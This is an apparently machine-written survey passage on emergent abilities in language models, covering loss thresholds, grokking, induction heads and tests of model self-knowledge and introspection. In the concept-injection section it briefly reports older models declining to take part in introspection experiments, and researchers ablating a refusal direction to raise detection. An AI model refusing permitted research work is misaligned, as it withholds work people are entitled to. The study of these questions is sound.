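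The 2022 catalogue reports three multiple-choice tasks on which the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers changed together as LaMDA models grew, then separated at about the scale where accuracy rose. A forecaster who tracked only the right answer's log-probability would have missed the separation.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Sheng Lu and colleagues argued instead that most emergent abilities are really one ability, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than chance on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge of Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words, an ability that Wei and colleagues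 had already classed as improving smoothly.

If Lu's team is right, researchers have one ability to forecast instead of dozens. In Krakauer and colleagues' summary of the argument, larger models get predictably better at using examples, and instruction tuning also makes them better at following instructions. But in-context learning can't be sufficient for every ability in the catalogue, because the largest GPT-3 model could use examples to do arithmetic and still failed Word in Context when the prompt contained an example.

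Berti and colleagues doubt that the result still applies, because later models score far higher on difficult tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got 96.4% on grade-school mathematics problems. But such models have had much more post-training, so their scores don't measure what pretraining alone would have produced. Lu's explanation could be right about the models in the 2022 catalogue and matter less for later ones.

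It also gives a reason metacognitive training might work on a small model when prompting fails. A small model that judges its own answers badly after seeing a few examples may just be poor at learning from prompts, and fine-tuning could avoid that problem.

### Later reanalyses

Most of the earlier debate concerned a few well-known model families. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, used 1,186 models from a public leaderboard, ranging from 10 million to 180 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the models' scores on six benchmarks, allowing for differences in architecture, and concluded that no ability appeared suddenly after a flat stretch and that scores became less predictable above about 7 billion parameters. Berti and colleagues report that a later version of the analysis added 4,569 models on six harder benchmarks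 and again found no sharp transitions.

A large sample makes chance results less likely, but pooling so many models can hide jumps. If one family improves suddenly at 5 billion parameters and another at 50 billion, their average rises in smaller steps, and with hundreds of models it could look like a slope. The models also weren't independent. About 63% were fine-tuned, probably including many versions of the same originals, and a fifth of the sample had between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters. On MMLU, one of the tests in the 2022 catalogue, Sun and colleagues themselves describe no increase until about 1.3 billion parameters.

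Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that a benchmark score can stay flat as models grow because opposite trends on easy and hard questions cancel out. Performance on hard questions first got worse with scale and then better. Performance on easy questions got better, then worse, then better again. The overall score barely moved until the larger models began improving on the easy questions again.

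Luck in training can also produce a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of models that differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the starting values of the parameters. On some tasks the copies split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, and the chance of doing well rose gradually with scale. Developers usually publish only one model of each size, so a graph of their scores could show either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on which copies they happened to get.

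The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used continuous metrics, so the choice of metric doesn't explain it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports related results for Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Across ten training runs at each size, some abilities appeared abruptly and at random times.

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides are wrong to look for emergence in benchmark scores. In physics, emergence means that a large system can be described by new and simpler rules. Engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe, for example, without tracking each molecule. The equivalent in a language model would be a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability, and a graph of benchmark scores can't reveal such a mechanism, whether the curve is smooth or abrupt.

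Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and note that researchers haven't applied it to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed. On the original dispute, they conclude that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all, which is probably the fairest reading of the evidence. The stricter definition helps researchers understand models, but it doesn't solve the problem of forecasting, because an ability without a compact mechanism could still appear at a scale nobody predicted.

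### Few sizes and many differences

Most of the families in the catalogue have too few members to locate a threshold precisely, as the gaps just below their largest models show:

| Family | Number of sizes | Two largest models (parameters) | Gap in parameters | Gap in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 13 and 175 billion | 13× | 14× |
| LaMDA | 13 | 69 and 137 billion | 2× | 5× |
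| Gopher | 4 | 7.1 and 280 billion | 39× | 43× |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 7.1 and 70 billion | 10× | 66× |
| PaLM | 3 | 62 and 540 billion | 9× | 9× |

The catalogue lists 280 billion parameters as the scale at which Gopher began to beat chance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The next smaller Gopher model had 7.1 billion parameters. The ability could have appeared anywhere between those two sizes, suddenly or gradually.

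Comparing model families fills some of the gaps but introduces other differences. Gopher and Chinchilla both did well on MMLU at around 5 × 10²³ FLOP, even though Gopher had four times as many parameters. This suggests that training compute is the better measure of scale. But PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, even though it had used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or differences in architecture could explain this, but say that testing every difference would cost too much.

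Thresholds have also moved since 2022. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning for arithmetic, got 98.5% to 100% of simple addition problems right. They have far fewer parameters than GPT-3, but it is less clear that they needed less compute. Meta trained one of them, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, on about 15 trillion tokens. This took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as training the largest GPT-3 model.

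The catalogue gives a threshold of 52 billion parameters for asking models whether their own answers are true. This threshold also rests on few models. It comes from a single family with four sizes, the second largest of which had 12 billion parameters.

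## Controlled training runs

Researchers who train their own models can vary one factor at a time while holding fixed the data, architecture and other factors that differ between published models. They can also save copies of a model during training (checkpoints), repeat a run with a different random seed, or alter part of the network to see what depends on it. Training is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models.

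### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same architecture and tokenizer. They followed three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, through training on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss.

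The results for the three model sizes fell on the same curve. At a given loss, a small model trained on a lot of text did about as well as a large one trained on less. On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

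Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. The average probability of the right option rose above chance at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, where lower is better, began to improve earlier, but they argue that this did not show that the models had learned anything about the questions. If each of the four options is right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75 without knowing any more about the questions. Until the loss fell to 2.2, the models did no better than 0.75.

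This is also a fair objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' use of the Brier score to remove LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks. Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest LaMDA model beat uninformed guessing on those tasks, but they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had normalised the score. Du and colleagues did not try continuous metrics on the mathematics problems, so exact match may explain part of the threshold on those problems.

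A threshold in loss differs from a threshold in size because a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text. Suppose E in the Chinchilla formula is 1.7, so a loss threshold of 2.2 leaves 0.5 for the penalties for finite parameters and finite text. A large model with a parameter penalty of 0.2 reaches the threshold when its text penalty falls to 0.3. A smaller model with a parameter penalty of 0.3 needs a text penalty of 0.2. If α is one third and β is 0.3, the smaller model has about 30% as many parameters and needs about four times as much text.

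This example still has a minimum size. A model with 6% of the large model's parameters has a parameter penalty of 0.5, so no finite amount of text would give it the ability. But this minimum is far below the size at which the ability would appear if every model trained on the same amount of text, as the GPT-3 models roughly did.

Forecasters can predict loss fairly well, so loss thresholds would help them, but only after some model has crossed the threshold and its value is known. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to Du and colleagues' mixture of text and tokens. They tested models by prompting, and they cite earlier research in which models with the same pretraining loss performed differently after fine-tuning. A loss threshold for prompting a model to check its work might therefore not hold for training it to do so.

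### Same size, different outcomes

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 random seeds per size, then tested them on 40 digits. As network size increased, the most common score jumped, while the average rose more smoothly because the share of successful copies increased gradually.

Here is an invented example in which a successful copy scores 80% and an unsuccessful one scores 0%:

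| Model size | Copies that learn the skill | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 72% | 80% |

A developer who trains one model of each size has a 68% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 80%, which could come between any two neighbouring sizes. The chance that at least one model will do worse than a smaller one is 28%. Averaging a few runs helps, but the average can still jump. The chance of getting exactly 0%, 0%, 80% and 80% falls from 29% with one run at each size to about 9% with the average of two.

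Zhao and colleagues found what looks like a real minimum size. Successful copies appeared abruptly when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to use.) The most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one network of each size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

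They also tested Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions. For each mixture, they trained 80 copies of the smaller model with different seeds. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most of these copies scored near zero because they didn't give valid multiple-choice answers. At 10%, the copies split into two groups. Above 20%, every copy did about as well as random guessing or better. The larger model consistently reached that level at 10%.

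Adding examples of the task therefore had much the same effect on the small model as adding parameters. This is encouraging for metacognitive training, which also works by adding examples of a skill that is rare in ordinary text. However, the comparison between the two sizes is imperfect because the larger model went through its data five times and the smaller one only twice. The skill also consisted mostly of answering in the right format.

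If metacognitive training is equally sensitive to the seed, one failed run on a small model is weak evidence that the model is too small. If each run had a 10% chance of success, five runs would all fail 59% of the time.

The split also complicates the idea of a loss threshold, because models near the threshold can have almost the same loss but differ in whether they have a skill. The copies' losses on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, even though their exam results formed two.

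Larger models can also learn the wrong rule more consistently. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, networks learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a wrong one, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. On test sentences where the rules disagreed, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they always followed the wrong rule. Training a model to judge solutions could also teach it a superficial rule.

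Real training runs may be less erratic than these experiments suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across runs, although a few differed substantially.

### Sudden learning within a single run

The best-known sudden change during language model training is the formation of induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that these heads formed early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

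In the same period, the models became much better at using context. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The typical probability of the right token had been less than 1.2 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th, and it became about 1.5 times as high. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model got better at completing the name "Dursley" once the name had appeared. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

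Olsson and colleagues also had evidence that the heads caused the improvement. A standard network needs two layers to form an induction head, and one-layer models never improved much. When they changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too, and deeper ones improved earlier. In small models that lacked certain other components, removing the heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from context. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, and some of it comes from only 15 checkpoints.

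After the change, the benefit from context was about the same in models of many sizes. Induction heads are therefore a clear case of a jump during training without a jump across sizes, apart from the step from one layer to two. This measure of in-context learning doesn't capture whatever makes large models better at learning tasks from a few examples.

A network's behaviour can change suddenly even when many of its components change gradually. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small network whose loss fell suddenly to near zero as its induction heads formed. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many heads in controlled experiments develop this behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produces the sharp change.

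Grokking is a more extreme case, in which a network memorises its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a network with about 400,000 parameters on half of all the division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It got almost all the training problems right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved little until 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only at close to a million. Anyone who stopped training after 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

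The time needed to learn the rule depended heavily on the amount of data. On another task, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of the problems, removing 1% of the data increased the typical learning time by 40 to 50%. With larger datasets, accuracy on new problems tended to follow training accuracy more closely. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks, so the long delay isn't inherent to the task.

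*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines networks that had grokked modular addition. The networks had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle. The researchers used this finding to define progress measures, quantities that track how far a mechanism has developed. These showed that the rotation mechanism grew gradually while accuracy on new problems was still poor. The network later removed what it had memorised, and accuracy rose.

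In language models, too, internal changes can come before test scores improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes models that fill in missing words. Attention patterns that follow grammar appeared in these models before their scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement.

A progress measure for self-checking could in principle show whether an apparently useless training run was close to succeeding, but researchers would need to know what to measure. Nanda and colleagues derived their measures from networks that had already learned the task, and the survey notes that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is similarly retrospective. It also cautions that the quantitative findings on grokking may not apply to pretraining large language models.

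### Breakthroughs under continuous metrics

More recent experiments have found sudden learning that a thresholded metric can't explain. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the study of Pythia models by Baherwani and colleagues, included a task in which models had to continue a repeated sequence. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned it, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

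The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints. The checkpoints were up to 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

The researchers then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could apparently do most of the task already but wasn't drawing information from the right tokens.

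Finding the right tokens is harder in longer texts. Baherwani and colleagues trained networks on an artificial task in which each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The networks could learn it with rows of up to 256 cells but made no progress in 10,000 steps with rows of 512, although the rule was equally simple. When the researchers pushed the network's attention towards the right cells, it started learning after about 100 steps, whatever the row length. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so it takes about four times as long when the context is twice as long.

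Finding a mistake in a long solution also requires attention to particular earlier tokens. If the same difficulty applies, small models might learn sooner to check their work when trained on short solutions or on examples that mark the faulty step, though neither experiment tested this.

Other breakthroughs may be invisible because the overall loss averages over many skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) followed the loss on individual examples, split each change by the direction in which the parameters had moved, and grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways at similar times. For a model learning three-digit addition, the loss curves alone revealed groups for the different digit positions. Splitting the changes by direction also revealed a group for carrying a digit. A search through many directions could find some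 patterns by chance, but that is less likely here because carrying is a real component of addition.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, offer weaker evidence. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and found a sudden change in its vocabulary that the loss curve did not show. One of their measures, the number of correctly spelled words, could create a jump in the same way as exact match.

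### Why a jump in training needn't be a jump across sizes

Together, these experiments are good evidence that networks can learn some skills abruptly, even under continuous metrics. Whether this produces a jump across model sizes depends on when training stops. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model suddenly learn a skill after 200, 100 and 50 billion tokens, respectively. If all three stop at 150 billion, the skill seems to require at least the medium size. If they stop at 250 billion, all three have it, so there is no threshold. If the number of tokens needed doesn't depend on size, as with induction heads, there is no threshold at any stopping point after the skill is learned.

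Some thresholds would remain even with longer training, because a network can be too small to represent the solution. But the minimum sizes in these experiments were tiny, often two or three layers, and the tasks were simple. Repeating a sequence depends on a few earlier tokens, while checking a proof probably depends on many skills. Even if a model learned each skill suddenly, its ability to check proofs could improve gradually, or it could jump when the model learned the last essential skill.

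None of these experiments isolated a metacognitive skill, so they don't show which of these patterns self-checking follows. To test this directly, researchers would train models of several sizes on the same text, with many seeds at each size, and vary how many examples of self-checking the text contained. They would record the probability of a correct verdict throughout training. If self-checking required a minimum model size, models below that size would fail with every seed, no matter how many examples they saw or how long they trained.

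## Tests of what models know about themselves

Other researchers have tested whether finished models of different sizes can judge their own answers, mostly without training them for the test. Their results are relevant to the claim that larger models have more metacognitive ability even before metacognitive training.

### P(True) and P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens.

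For their first measure, P(True), the researchers have the model answer a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. They then put the question and the answer into a new prompt and ask whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for most answers and poorly calibrated. Twenty solved examples improved calibration a lot but did less to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. On short questions, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

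Larger models did better on almost every task. When the researchers kept only the answers with a P(True) above 50%, accuracy rose, and it rose more in larger models. Kadavath and colleagues also had the models judge each other's answers. Larger models were better judges, but their answers were harder to judge. They still judged their own answers better than smaller models judged theirs.

The Brier score did not show this improvement on programming problems. It did not get better with model size, because the smallest models almost always failed. Suppose a model gets 2% of problems right and gives every answer a P(True) of zero. Its Brier score is 0.02, where lower is better. A model that gets half the problems right, and gives its right answers a P(True) of 80% and its wrong ones 20%, scores 0.04, even though it is far better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

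The other measure, P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, made before it proposes one. The model must be trained to estimate this. For each trivia question, the researchers collected 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times labeled "known" and 10 times labeled "unknown". They then added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the label.

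The researchers scored P(IK) by the chance that it is higher for a question the model can answer than for one it can't. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing gives 0.5. After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on filling in a missing word in a passage. Larger models generally transferred better to new tasks. P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added the relevant Wikipedia article.

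P(IK) could measure only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data, using questions that only one of them could answer. P(IK) averaged 46% to 48% in the model that could answer and 41% in the one that couldn't, so P(IK) contains a little information about the particular model.

### Was 52 billion parameters a threshold?

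Wei and colleagues listed P(True) as an emergent technique because only the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was better calibrated with it than with the usual method, which takes the probability that the model gives to each answer option. Kadavath and colleagues reported that calibration improved with size, and did not describe a threshold at 52 billion parameters.

The evidence fits a crossover better than a sharp threshold. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of answers that are right. In an invented example, it falls across the four sizes from 0.10 to 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05 with the usual method, and from 0.25 to 0.17, 0.10 and 0.04 with the true/false question. Neither series jumps, but the true/false question gives the lower error only at the largest size. Calibration error is a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain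 the result.

The crossover scale would probably change with the number of examples in the prompt, and it may not concern self-knowledge. Wei and colleagues describe models judging their own answers, but the comparison probably comes from a graph of models judging answer options that the researchers supplied.

Training after pretraining can also change a model's calibration without changing what it knows. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but flattening their probabilities by a fixed amount largely fixed this on three tests. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) proposes a theory of why calibration arises in pretraining. The theory predicts good calibration for pretrained models that answer directly, but not for models that have had post-training or that reason before answering.

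### Separating self-knowledge from task skill

A model can be perfectly calibrated and have no idea which of its answers are wrong. Here are three invented models, each answering 100 questions with two options:

| | Accuracy | Right when more confident | Right when less confident | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | – (always 80% confident) | – | 0 |
| Model B | 80% | 55 of 61 | 25 of 39 | about 1 |
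| Model C | 60% | 30 of 45 | 30 of 55 | about 1 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, and B is also well calibrated if it states 90% confidence in the first group and 64% in the second. But only B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

The M-ratio in the last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. The theory assumes that each question gives the model some evidence, a number that tends to be higher when one option is right than when the other is. d′ is the distance between the number's averages in these two cases, measured in standard deviations. For a model that doesn't favour either option, 80% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's pattern of confidence. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. A ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence reflects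 all the evidence behind its answers.

Model C's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much less well than model B's, but the two have the same M-ratio. C has weaker evidence about the questions and monitors that evidence just as well. If C were a small model and B a large one, a researcher who measured only the separation would wrongly conclude that monitoring improves with size. Park and colleagues' self-knowledge score, which rose with size in untrained Qwen models, has this weakness because it measures separation.

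*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends using the M-ratio where possible, but notes that recent research has challenged the view that the ratio is independent of task skill. The ratio also requires tasks with a choice between two options. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that applying it to open-ended questions pushes it towards 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge.

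Cacioli therefore used a different measure, the percentage by which knowing a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answering trivia questions, the reduction ranged from 15% to 30%, and it was smallest for the most accurate model. On a second set of questions, accuracy and self-knowledge had no consistent relationship.

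This measure adjusts for the proportion of right answers but doesn't fully remove the effect of task skill. It would be about 10% for Model B and 1% for Model C, even though both monitor themselves ideally.

Cacioli's work also shows that scoring errors can easily create a trend. Earlier versions reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was, without exception. But the scoring program missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. With better scoring, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

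### Two games

Models can learn to talk about their own uncertainty by imitating text, so Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted tests that psychologists use with animals instead of asking models about it. In these tests, the animal can decline a trial when it is unsure.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. It has already seen how the teammate did on similar questions, and its goal is to maximise the team's score. If the model and the teammate each get 60% of questions right, independently, a model with perfect self-knowledge would delegate exactly the 40% it would get wrong and the team would score 84%, compared with 60% if it delegated at random.

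Ackerman first tested each model on the questions without a teammate, then measured whether it tended to keep the ones it had got right. He controlled for visible clues such as the topic and length of the question. Many of the models showed a real but small effect. The highest correlation for any model on any of the four question sets was 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in decisions. Where a model's token probabilities were available, Ackerman also compared its decisions with its earlier uncertainty over the answer options, and the highest correlation was almost 0.5.

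Most models got little practical benefit. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets. Models also relied on misleading clues; several passed on questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those.

In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman gave the model a question it had already answered, told it that its earlier answer was wrong without showing that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid repeating it. As a control, Ackerman told the model that its response had been lost and asked it to choose again. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game, the increase is 30 of a possible 80 percentage points, or 38%. The best models achieved about half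 of the possible increase.

A model could also change its answers by guessing, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. Ackerman tested for each of these behaviors on the multiple-choice questions. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had success on both question sets that none of these behaviors could explain.

Newer models generally did better at both games. All of them dated from 2024 or 2025, and Ackerman plotted them in rough order of overall capability, not strictly by release date. In the Delegate Game, the trend was statistically significant on three of the four question sets. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-5 could report, about as well as people can, how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision, while GPT-4o could not.

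A trend over release dates is weak evidence about scale because developers changed the training data, post-training and amount of computation at the same time, and they rarely disclose parameter counts. Ackerman's results give reasons to suspect post-training in particular. OpenAI's models nearly always answered more questions themselves than was optimal, and GPT-5 did so often enough that this may explain its poor result. The three models that passed every check in the Second Chance Game also came from OpenAI, and one of them was a "Mini" version. If size were the main cause, larger models from other companies should have passed too.

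### Concept injection

The games test whether a model uses information about itself. Concept injection tests whether it can report a change researchers have made inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) applies this method to Anthropic's Claude models.

A model's internal activity at each token is a long list of numbers. To find the numbers that stand for "all caps", Lindsey recorded the activity while the model read text in capital letters and subtracted the activity for a control text. The result is a direction, v. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought, and while it processed this prompt, added the direction at one layer:

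new activity = old activity + α × v

Here α sets the strength of the injection. In successful trials, the model wrote that it noticed something and then named the concept. It reported the injection before the concept had affected its written output, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength, and other Claude models succeeded less often. Lindsey also inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply. The model normally called the word an accident, but it called the word intentional if Lindsey had injected the "bread" direction beforehand. Opus 4 and 4.1 also showed this effect most strongly.

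The models that did best were the most capable in the study, which suggests that introspection improves with general ability. But Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, and post-training made a large difference. Some older models were reluctant to take part, and versions of them trained not to refuse requests performed better. In a different test, every model, including the less capable ones, could strengthen its internal representation of a word when told to think about it.

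Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, separated the effect of post-training from that of size. They examined OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers have published copies from each stage of training. After pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning, the model could not distinguish real injections from controls, and often reported an injection when there was none. The ability appeared at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to train the model to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one.

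The researchers then repeated this stage in several ways, starting from the copy that had been through supervised fine-tuning. Training on pairs of responses raised the detection rate to 14 percentage points above the false alarm rate, while training only on the preferred responses left it 14 points below. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in whether they have the ability.

Before post-training, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without one. Without the control trials, it might have seemed able to detect injections. After post-training, it detected only 11% of injections at one strength but raised no false alarms. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 64% and false alarms to 7%. The model could apparently detect many more injections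 than it reported by default.

Macar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Some features in Gemma's later layers push it towards answering "no" when someone asks about an injected thought. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to unusual activity and suppress the features that favour "no". The researchers did not find this circuit in the model before post-training.

### Small open models and sceptical studies

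Smaller open models can do some of these things. Removing the refusal direction increased detection in four more models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which models with about 8 to 70 billion parameters were given labelled examples of their own internal activity and could often report on it better than chance. These results make it unlikely that only very large models have such abilities. They don't show how the abilities grow with size, because the models' post-training and the tests differed.

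Sceptics question whether such results show introspection. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the sceptics' studies. Hahami and colleagues found that an injection can bias a model towards saying "yes", whatever the question. Lederman and Mahowald found that models could notice a disturbance without reliably identifying its content. According to Singh and colleagues, a model can pass some tests by using clues in the prompt or by detecting that something is abnormal. Tang and colleagues showed that an accurate report can depend on a signal that merely accompanies the one the model is supposed to report.

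Macar and colleagues partly answer the first objection. They paired injections with their exact opposites, and for 23% of the pairs made from easily detected concepts, both injections led to a "yes". That could not happen if injections worked only by pushing the model along a single "yes" direction. The result doesn't answer the objection about abnormality. A model might detect only that something in its processing is abnormal, which would be a real form of monitoring but would not help it explain why it chose an answer.

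Rubin and colleagues tested how hard the task really is. They gave OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activity during one of them and asked which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to answer the same question. For the 32-billion-parameter model, with a strong disturbance at the first layer:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
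|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98% | 11% (chance) |
| Finished pretrained model | 99% | 90% |

Even a network with random parameters carried usable information about where the disturbance was, so having that information is not a sign of self-knowledge. The model learned during training to report it, and for this task it needed no post-training to do so. Success also depended heavily on the set-up. When the disturbance came at a slightly later layer, the finished model's accuracy was only 38%.

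This seems to conflict with Macar and colleagues' finding that detection requires preference training, but the tasks differ. A model that says "yes" too readily will fail to tell injections from controls, whereas it can't answer "yes" when asked which sentence changed. Preference training may mostly teach a model when to say "no".

### A claimed phase transition

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* makes the most explicit claim of a threshold. It used probes for six internal states and reports a phase transition at around 10 billion parameters. But none of its models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, so the change could have come anywhere in that range.

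The threshold also depends on the pass mark. The paper counts a state as robustly detectable if the probe is at least 80% accurate. None of the six states met this standard in the smallest model, and all six did at 14 billion parameters, one of them with exactly 80%. But the average accuracy went from 63% to 85%, which could easily be part of a steady rise.

Replacing accuracy with a continuous metric doesn't remove every step. If the activity when a state is present and when it is absent forms two overlapping bell curves, 63% accuracy puts their centres about 0.7 standard deviations apart, and 85% puts them 2.1 apart. The next model, with 30 billion parameters, was more than 99% accurate, which requires a gap of at least 4.7. Measured this way, the rise from 14 to 30 billion parameters is larger than the rise from 0.6 to 14 billion. The 100% ceiling on accuracy partly hides this, along with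 any further improvement in the largest model.

But the 30-billion-parameter model also has a different design. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Sorting the five models by the number they use gives a different picture:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Total parameters | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 63% |
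| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 30 billion | almost 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 14 billion | 85% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 235 billion | 100% |

Accuracy doesn't rise steadily with either measure of size. Llama 4 Scout has more than seven times as many parameters as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but did worse. For one of the six states, Scout's probe was less accurate than guessing.

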